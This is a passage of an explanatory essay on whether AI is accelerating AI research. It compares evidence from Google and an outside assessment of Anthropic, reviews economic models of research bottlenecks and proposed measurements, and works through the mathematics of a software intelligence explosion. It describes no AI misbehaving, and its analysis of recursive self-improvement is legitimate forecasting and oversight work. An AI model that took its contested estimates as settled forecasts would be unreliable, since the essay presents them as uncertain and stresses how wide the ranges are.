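These results don't refute the apple-picking model, which allows each generation to reach higher, but they show that the reach can rise a long way in half a year. They also expose a weakness in the model. If a low apple is simply one that agents can pick, any discovery will fit the model afterwards. The model can still be tested because it predicts that agents will stall, and it would be wrong if they kept making large gains on the same problem without a better AI model or new human ideas.

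### Are proofs easier because they are cheap to check?

One possible explanation for the contrast between the autumn discoveries and the CRUX failures is that a computer can check a proof. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, 10,000 attempts will include about 10 correct proofs, and a proof checker can easily find them. Now suppose that the attempts are research proposals, and that a reviewer recognises every good one but also approves 1% of the bad ones. The reviewer will approve about 10 good proposals and 100 bad ones, so a laboratory that follows the advice will waste about 10 of every 11 experiments.

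It is also easier to train models on tasks whose results are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. The method is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction.

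The CRUX agents used older models than the ones behind most of the autumn discoveries, so model quality could explain the difference instead. Evidence from late 2026 makes this less likely. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including GPT-6.2 Astra, the model credited with the network algorithm.

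Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Entries in the NanoGPT competition are very easy to score, yet the AI contributions in the spring were small. Mathematics and software engineering both allow automatic checks, but progress in them differs. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The CRUX agents also had a check, which repeatedly showed that their papers weren't good enough, but they lacked a way to use that result to design a better experiment.

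Scale and a clear question probably matter as well. The Navier–Stokes agents ran for up to 880,000 hours in total, or about a hundred years, whereas each CRUX project lasted six days. Mathematicians had also stated the problem exactly and agreed long ago that it was worth solving, so much of the work of choosing a problem was done before the agents started. Researchers could test these explanations by giving an open-ended question about AI to thousands of the newest agents. If the agents still failed, the most likely reason would be the lack of an easy way to check their work.

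AI research contains both kinds of work. Making a program run faster is like searching for a proof, because a computer can score each attempt within minutes. Decisions about what to put into the next big training run can't be tested that quickly. Karpathy's agent was wrong 97% of the time, which was tolerable because each test took about five minutes. If each test had required a week-long training run, the same 700 attempts, run one after another, would have taken more than 13 years. For this reason, Cunningham and Shetty expect the early, large-scale stage of training to be hard for agents. If small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, agents could make many of these training decisions even if their judgement didn't improve.

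## Has AI progress as a whole sped up, and which model does that fit?

If AI does a growing share of AI research, the pace of AI progress should eventually change. In autumn 2026, the evidence about two leading companies seemed to conflict. Google found no significant acceleration, while outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

### Google's steady index

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October with the company's new top model, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the work while people stay involved.

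The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind. The share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people, so AI handled only about 12% of them mostly on its own.

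Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International also connects it with a faster release schedule, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Release dates are weak evidence of faster research, though. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon was Google's first model above its smaller Flash line in more than seven months, so the burst of releases followed a long gap.

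The statements in the safety report and the interview could both be true. Ideas get harder to find, so even steady progress takes growing research effort. If AI now supplies the extra effort that used to come from hiring, it is a major factor in Google's progress even though the index rises no faster than before. Still, a company has some reason to downplay acceleration in a safety report and emphasize it in an interview.

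Google may have had more lost effort to replace than its rivals. In August, SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* described many departures from DeepMind's reinforcement-learning teams and poor allocation of its computing power. The article also gave Google zero chance of reaching the frontier again. That forecast was badly wrong, since within two months Google's Argon had matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an outside index, but the departures would still help explain why Google progressed at an ordinary rate despite having plenty of AI-written code.

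### Anthropic's doubling

The main evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

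The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR thinks the true figure is around two, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

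METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. The published evidence makes a good case that the index rose faster, but outsiders must largely trust METR about the cause, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section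 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

Several people who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

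### Steeper slopes and sudden jumps

Anthropic's public models alone don't clearly show a change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz grants that they could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. Models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released make that reading harder to believe. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

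A one-off jump and a steeper slope can look the same for a while. If an index used to rise by 10 points a year, a jump of 10 points followed by the old rate would raise it by 20 points after one year, and so would a doubled rate. After two years, the total rise would be 30 points with the jump and 40 with the doubled rate. One year of data can therefore fit either case, unless it includes enough models to show how the index moved during the year. A single large investment in training could produce the jump, whereas lasting help from AI should make the slope steeper.

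Other measures of progress are just as open to dispute. Earlier estimates had AI's time horizon doubling every four to seven months, and a recent one gives 3.6 months. That is 1.9 times as fast as the slowest earlier estimate, but only 1.1 times as fast as the fastest. The horizons themselves are also uncertain. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the figure for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

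Google's top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 30 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 53 with Argon in a little over seven months, with Gemini 3.8 Flash reaching 41 in between. Argon uses an average of 62,000 output tokens (chunks of text) per task, while GPT-6 Astra gets the same score with 27,000. Letting models write more before they answer can raise a company's score without any improvement in the underlying research. A company that has fallen behind can also improve quickly by adopting what others already know.

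### What people outside the companies have discovered

If AI can speed up research, discoveries that anyone can count should become more frequent. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* uses public data to look for a change around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest change is in software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could exploit. The last column below shows the incomplete 2026 figures as a yearly rate.

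| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (file transfers) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI is credited with finding 42% of the cURL vulnerabilities but only 11% of those in Firefox and 1.3% of those in Microsoft products. People may be using AI without mentioning it, or spending more on looking for flaws. More discoveries also don't mean proportionally more value. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a discovery, so that gap may narrow.

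In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. New combinatorics papers roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, which shows more activity but not necessarily more progress. Well-known lists of open problems are a better guide to importance, but they are too short to show a reliable trend. AI helped solve three problems from these lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, for which it helped find a counterexample. The case for acceleration has become much stronger since August, when six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still open. AI has since helped solve two of them, Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

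METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on optimisation, which means making a program or algorithm more efficient. AI set the latest acknowledged record in one competition to train an image classifier, cutting the time by 23%, and made five contributions to the NanoGPT competition. None of these was especially large by past standards. The chess program Stockfish has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model for only one change, which made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi, which solves planning problems for businesses, became 13% faster in one annual release and less than 1% faster in the latest.

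One of the seven series went out of date within months. As of August, the best known exponent for matrix multiplication had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, and every step was a human proof. OpenAI's faster method, published in October, lowered it to 2.25, a fall about fifty times as large. The November proof that no lower exponent is possible then ended the series. The change shows that a flat record is weak evidence about the next few months. It doesn't show that optimisation in general has sped up, because the exponent describes what happens as the matrices grow without limit, and a lower one needn't make a training run any faster.

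Secrecy could explain some of the flat series, because AI companies have good reasons to hide improvements to their training methods. Some have also made their public models less useful for this kind of work. But Stockfish's development is public, and secret improvements to it would be worth little to an AI company, so a lack of spending is a more plausible explanation for its flat series. Companies have spent large sums on finding vulnerabilities, including up to $100 million in free model use promised by Anthropic alone, and nobody has spent anything like that on chess programs.

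### What each model predicts

The models' predictions differ in more than the pace of progress. The predictions in the table are for a laboratory where AI is already good at coding and keeps improving.

| Model | Staff time | Spending | Gain from a better coding tool | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Moves to tasks AI doesn't speed up | Moves to whatever is scarcest, such as reviewers or experiment compute | Small, and smaller each time | Nearly flat until AI speeds up the slowest task, then a jump |
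| Average-skill | Moves towards work that AI makes more productive | Moves to computing power for AI workers | Large for as long as the tool improves | Rises from the start with total AI labour |
| Task-by-task | Concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks | Moves to machines as they take over tasks, then drifts back to people | Large while AI labour is scarce, small once it is plentiful | Rises slowly at first and fastest near full automation |
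| Apple-picking | Goes to problems that agents have stopped making progress on | Surges towards agents after each release, then returns to people | A jump from each new model, but little from extra copies | A burst after each release, then the old rate |

Google's figures look like the weakest-link row. AI writes most of the code, people still have to guide most changes, and the index hasn't turned upwards. But the early stage of task-by-task automation looks the same, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether a jump or a gradual rise will follow.

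Anthropic's figures fit the weakest-link model less well. Work has piled up at code review, as that model predicts, but the index appears to be rising twice as fast as before while Claude leads only about a quarter of the company's research work, measured by staff time. An average-skill model allows this, and so does a task-based model in which AI makes people much faster at the tasks people still lead.

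The discovery data match the apple-picking model best. When agents became able to find a new range of software flaws, reports multiplied within months, while heavily tuned programs such as Stockfish improved at their old rate. The model also predicts that agents will mostly find the easier flaws. This is true of cURL, where 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. But low severity isn't quite the same as easy to find, and the low-severity share of all cURL vulnerabilities fell from 2025 to 2026.

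A stronger test would track these counts while a project keeps using the same AI model on a fixed version of its software, since new code and better AI models both bring new flaws within reach. Under apple-picking, reports should fall as the flaws that the AI can find run out, even if the project runs more copies. Under an average-skill model, extra copies should keep finding more.

### How a real speed-up could stay hidden

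Google's steady index is weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. Suppose AI fully automates 12% of a lab's work and speeds up nothing else. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), research effort can't rise above 1/(1 − 0.12), or 1.14 times its earlier level, even if the AI is infinitely fast. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.29 times.

The effect on an index is smaller still, because research labour is only one source of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps in the opposite direction. AI capability depends on training compute as well as software, and improving software takes experiment compute as well as labour. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and σ between them is one, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. The steps below also assume that software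 accounts for half of the growth in capability.

| What AI does | Research labour | Software progress | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automates 12% and speeds up nothing else | 1.14 times | 1.07 times | 1.03 times as fast |
| Also makes people twice as fast at the other 88% | 2.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.25 times as fast |

The 12% comes from Google's figures for code changes, which cover only part of research, so the true share of automated work could be lower. But the second row may better reflect AI's effect, because an engineer who guides an AI through a code change can still finish it much faster than by hand.

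Google's work provides a small example of this dilution. In 2025 its AlphaEvolve system made one important operation in Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. The operation must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the original training time.

Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, a company releases a model every three months, and scores typically land about 2 points above or below the trend. After a year, the slope is uncertain by about 2.5 points a year in either direction, which is as large as the gain in the table's second row. Even if the earlier trend were known exactly, it would take almost two years to distinguish that gain from chance with any confidence, and more than seven years for the gain in the first row. A doubling of the pace would stand out within a year. Google's index is therefore decent evidence that the company's progress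 hadn't doubled, but its researchers could still have become twice as productive.

Better models also lag behind better tools, because companies need months to train and test a model. If a model is released six months after the research it uses, Argon mostly reflects how Google worked in April, when AI was heavily involved in 44% of code changes instead of 91%. Any gain from September's tools would then appear in models released in spring 2027.

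Changes in other inputs could push the index either way. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. More chips would speed up progress even if AI didn't help researchers, while a loss of experienced staff would slow it down. The index could therefore stay steady because nothing changed or because large changes cancelled out. Anthropic's index has the same problem. METR's confidence that AI causes most of the acceleration depends on having seen enough of the company's internal data to separate these causes.

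### What a doubling would imply

If METR is right about Anthropic, the result is evidence about σ. AI would account for 80% of the 0.9 acceleration, so AI alone would have made capabilities progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software accounts for half of that progress and training compute grew at its usual rate, software progress must have become about 2.4 times as fast.

How much AI must speed up researchers to achieve this depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and experiment compute. If the two have equal weight and experiment compute grows at its usual rate, the required speed-up is about 6 times at σ = 1 and 10 times at σ = 0.71. At σ = 0.5 it is impossible, because even unlimited labour would only double the pace. METR's estimate is therefore evidence against labour and compute being strong complements, but it isn't decisive. If labour has a weight of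 70%, the limit at σ = 0.5 rises to 3.3 times the usual pace, so the acceleration would be possible. AI may also have reduced the compute each experiment needs, which has the same effect as adding experiment compute.

Cotra, who assumes σ = 1 and allows for a wider range of speed-ups, gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing speed-up to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. People may still overestimate their gains as much as the developers in METR's first trial did. Correcting for that gives about 8 times, within the range that METR's estimate seems to require.

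Even if the 26% of research work that Claude leads took people no time, an overall speed-up of 6 to 10 times would require them to do the other 74% between 4 and 7 times as fast at σ = 0, or between 3 and 5.5 times as fast at σ = 0.5. Either AI is already helping a great deal with work that people lead, or the estimate of the overall speed-up is too high. In the first case, the automated share α, which most task-based forecasts rely on, would leave out most of AI's effect.

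This evidence also fits badly with the simplest apple-picking model, unless new AI models have come out so often that a series of bursts looks like a steadily higher rate. We could only tell the two apart during a period without better AI models.

### Measurements that would tell the models apart

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. The measures are meant to show how far automation has gone and how it affects progress and oversight, but several would also help to choose between the weakest-link and average-skill models.

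The most useful measurement is probably how researchers divide their time. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting this with automatic time-tracking software rather than relying on people's memories. A falling share of time spent on coding would point to complements, and a rising share to substitutes. A company would have to record coding separately from reviewing AI's code, since otherwise a bottleneck in review would be mistaken for researchers choosing to code more. It would also have to address employees' privacy concerns.

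How a company divides its computing power is a similar test of whether labour or experiments are the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute inside the company towards inference, which here means running AI workers. A company that finds extra AI workers useful should keep giving them more chips. If it stops while they are still getting cheaper and better, and puts new chips into experiments instead, experiments are probably the bottleneck.

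Compute's share of research spending is easier to calculate but harder to interpret. In the paper, a rising share is a possible sign of automation. But the share can fall as automation advances, because of Baumol's cost disease, and it can rise without automation if experiments get more expensive. The share is useful only alongside the records of staff time and compute use.

Compute efficiency is the best of the 14 measures for finding out whether software research itself has sped up. It measures how much less computing power developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If a given test score takes half as much compute as it did a year earlier, efficiency has doubled. Unlike every general capability index, this measure excludes growth in training compute. Measuring it well may require training extra models, and much of the improvement may appear only at large scale, so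 a company would need to test efficiency at more than one scale.

Records of defects would test the O-ring version of the weakest-link model. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the share of AI-produced code and analysis that is faulty at each level of human oversight. If one faulty step usually ruins a project, reducing defects should increase the number of useful results far more than speeding up coding does, but if teams catch most faults with little effort, the difference should be small.

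They also propose experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks, to show whether people still add anything and on which tasks. None of the 14 measures directly tests the apple-picking model, but these experiments could if researchers repeated them with several budgets. If agents stalled as their budgets grew while people kept making progress, that would support the apple-picking model over an average-skill model.

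According to Chan and colleagues, companies can report headcount, compute use and compute's share of spending relatively easily, while records of staff time take more work. Much of the necessary data already exists. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's figures on training compute in each area of research, and the company's analyses of how much AI speeds up the work. Anthropic withheld much of this from the public to avoid helping its competitors.

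Companies could get around that problem by reporting to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public, as the paper suggests for compute use and spending. But totals would hide differences between companies. If Google and Anthropic use similarly capable tools and only one has doubled its pace, the differences in how they divide their staff time and chips may be the best available clue to what holds research back.

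## How fast would AI progress become under each model?

A doubled pace of progress could stay doubled, fade, or keep rising. It keeps rising if better AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find. In a simple average-skill model where AI does all the research, a single number determines whether the pace keeps rising.

### One number for the feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the doublings need only 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and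 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, the AI would become infinitely efficient after eight months.

More generally, once AI does all the research, research effort is computing power times efficiency, or R = C·A. Putting this into the law of motion for ideas and dividing by A gives

Ȧ/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The left side is the percentage growth rate of software. With computing power fixed, it rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1. In the example with papers, r is about 0.6 in the slow case and 1.7 in the fast one.

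Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
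| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. At r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Duplicated effort reduces the acceleration. At r = 3 and λ = 0.5, each doubling is 21% shorter than the last, instead of the 37% it would be without duplication.

The one-month starting point is a guess. Forethought expects software efficiency to double every month or two after full automation, compared with about every six months in early 2025, because a company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But the first AI that can do all the work may need a lot of computing power. If it needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

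*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for a different quantity, the exponent in Ȧ = k·A^r, which equals 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when r is above 1 in either sense, so the two are easy to confuse. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 in Forethought's sense but 1.5 in Ord's. The estimates below are all of Forethought's r, λ/β.

### Estimates on both sides of one

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency improves with how fast research effort grows. If software efficiency doubles every six months and research effort doubles every year, r is 2.

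Eth and Davidson start from central estimates of r of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They then raise their estimate for two reasons, each of which they think could double r. The first is that better training methods combine with other gains, such as faster ways of running a model, and the second is that measures of efficiency miss new abilities. This gives them a range of about 1 to 4.

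Finally, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which a software-only explosion would lack. Each of these adjustments is a judgement and could move a typical estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

Tadepalli compares published estimates, including those in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and Ege Erdil and colleagues' *Estimating idea production* (2024).

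| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Several kinds of software |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Image recognition |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Image recognition |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |

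Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The estimates also measure somewhat different things. Several use the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI workers depends on the computing power needed to run one.

Even a correct estimate of r may not apply for long, because software on fixed hardware must eventually approach a physical limit, where r falls to zero. Forethought sees no reason to expect this limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can automate research. It also points out that the sooner such an AI arrives, the more likely r is to still be above 1. An r above 1 does not guarantee an explosion, however. Trammell argues that laboratories may not learn to coordinate AI workers as fast as the number of workers grows.

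### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli asks what happens if people still do some of the tasks and the tasks are complements. Progress then depends on improvements in efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research labour a given amount of computing power supplies on tasks that AI can do, and capability is the share of tasks that are automated, α. Under these definitions, an AI that writes better code than before at the same cost has become more efficient, though most people would call it more capable.

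Suppose that each 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. Research effort then has two limits:

1. It can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, L + X. In the long run, this grows in proportion to A^η.
2. It can't exceed the ceiling set by the human-only tasks, L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), which grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)).

Over time, research effort grows only as fast as the slower of these two limits. Ideas get harder to find in proportion to A^β, so growth accelerates only if R^λ grows faster than A^β. Both limits therefore have to rise fast enough:

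λ·η > β (efficiency)

λ·μ/(1 − σ) > β (capability)

Dividing each left-hand side by β gives the efficiency returns and the capability returns. Both must be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. The efficiency returns are the average-skill model's r, applied to the cost of running AI.

If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, a laboratory gets more and more AI workers, but they can still do only the same tasks. The tasks left to people become the bottleneck, and extra AI workers add almost nothing. To prevent this at λ = 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the human-only share has to shrink by more than 16% each time A doubles, or by more than 29% if σ is 0 instead.

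If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, the laboratory spreads a fixed number of AI workers over more tasks. Research effort can't rise above the total supply of labour, even if AI can do almost everything. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows.

### From time horizons to the automated share

Nobody outside the companies has a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore uses time horizons to estimate how fast the automated share grows. The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. It also assumes that the lengths of longer tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than h falls in proportion to h^(−k). The human-only share is then

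1 − α = (share of hours in tasks longer than h₀) × (h/h₀)^(−k)

where h is the time horizon and h₀ is the length at which the Pareto pattern begins, here four hours. Each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work.

Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, which means each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still had to do half of the work, three more doublings would cut their share to about 3%.

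The estimate of k comes from 96 of METR's test tasks, only 15 of which took people more than four hours and none more than 18.5 hours. Including all tasks above one hour lowers k to 0.52, at which each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Real open-source programming tasks give a k of 1.87, but METR had asked developers to choose tasks that would take no more than two hours, which makes long tasks look rarer than they are.

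A comparison with Anthropic's own figures also suggests that the test tasks don't represent research well. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in METR's measured tasks. With k at 1.31, an AI with a 40-hour time horizon should therefore be able to do about 96% of the work. But Anthropic reported in September that Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development. That gap is very large, even allowing for work that Claude could do but doesn't lead in practice.

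Tadepalli uses only the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, so the calculation could be right even if this level is wrong. But if real research contains many more long tasks, k may be lower too. Length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. The agents that spent six days writing research papers got through long stretches of engineering but failed at decisions that take a person much less time. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability only on the kinds of task in the test.

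### Close to a coin toss

The two returns are calculated from growth rates. According to Tadepalli, research staff at leading companies doubled about every 9.7 months, and AI efficiency doubled about every 9 months. Dividing the first figure by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli measures capability by a time horizon that doubles every 131 days, and counts only the 46% of that growth attributed to software, because growth from more training compute would stop if the number of chips were fixed. At σ = 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

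Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the combinations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on the model being right. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the combinations.

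Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. The 9-month doubling time is an average of four widely varying estimates. The highest, based on the falling price of running openly available models, has efficiency improving 3.2-fold a year, which would give returns of about 1.4. The lowest, which counts only gains that don't depend on larger training runs, has efficiency improving 2.6-fold over eleven years, which would give returns of only about 0.1. The lowest estimate has only a sixth of the weight in the average, but it may be especially relevant to an explosion with fixed chips, because training runs could no longer grow as they have.

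The estimate of efficiency returns may also be too high because Tadepalli measures research effort by counting staff, assuming that AI contributed little during the period. If AI tools had doubled each researcher's output over three years, total effort would have grown faster than headcount, and the estimate would fall to about 0.84. But Epoch AI's guess that software efficiency improves tenfold a year would raise the estimate to about 2.7 if that rate also applied to running AI workers.

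Returns only slightly above 1 would not produce a sudden takeoff. At 1.07, with no duplicated effort, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the last. The model would reach infinity in about 17 years if the first doubling took nine months, and in a little under two years if it took one month. Knowing that progress will accelerate therefore doesn't tell us how fast it will be when the acceleration begins.

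### Why σ hardly affects the outcome

Uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, which is surprising given how much of the debate is about σ. The share is small because σ appears only in the capability condition, and the estimated growth in capability is usually fast enough to meet that condition anyway. With the other inputs at their central values, the capability returns are still 1.35 at σ = 0, the strictest weakest-link case.

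A low σ makes little difference in the long run if AI keeps taking over a large fraction of the remaining tasks, but it matters more if automation is slow. At k = 0.52, the capability condition holds only if σ is above about 0.46. σ also affects speed, so two laboratories could both be heading for an explosion but progress at very different rates for years.

The 2% also refers only to σ between research tasks. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, so the simulation can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the feedback loop. If r must be above 3 when σ between labour and compute is 1, as Ho and Whitfill say, then Tadepalli's whole 95% range for efficiency returns would be too low, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

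The model also leaves out some reasons progress could be faster. It assumes that AI never automates every task, and that having much better research taste than any human only makes an AI more efficient at choosing experiments.

### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Software research that would slow down on its own could still accelerate with help from other sectors. Davidson and colleagues model a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI researchers. They add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

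As a simplified example, suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement by supplying more AI researchers. Each gain is then smaller than the last, and progress slows. If the same 1% also leads to a 0.2% improvement through better chips and 0.1% through larger research budgets, the total is 1.1%, and each gain is larger than the last, even though both added feedback loops are weak by themselves.

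This is why modest automation outside software can be enough for unlimited growth in their simulation. An estimate of r just below 1 is also less reassuring than it looks, because r covers only the software loop. But the added loops may be slow, and the effect on takeoff depends on how long each loop takes. Companies need years to build chip factories, while a software change can be ready in days.

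### How long each round takes

Most of these models assume that AI starts using each improvement immediately, but a laboratory often has to train a new AI model first. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time", and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

If A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A², and improvements take effect continuously, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If improvements take effect only once per unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is still extremely fast, but A is finite at every step. When each round of improvement takes a fixed time, a laboratory can complete only a finite number of rounds by any given date, and each round adds a finite amount.

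Progress can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years, so even a fixed improvement per generation makes progress infinite by then. If the generations instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no such date, however much AI improves in each generation.

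Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time, and distinguish it from acceleration that AI can sustain even if outside inputs don't grow. In Tadepalli's model, each implies the other. Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. For example, if AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third, and so on, it becomes about 310 times better in a year, but its capabilities remain finite at every later date.

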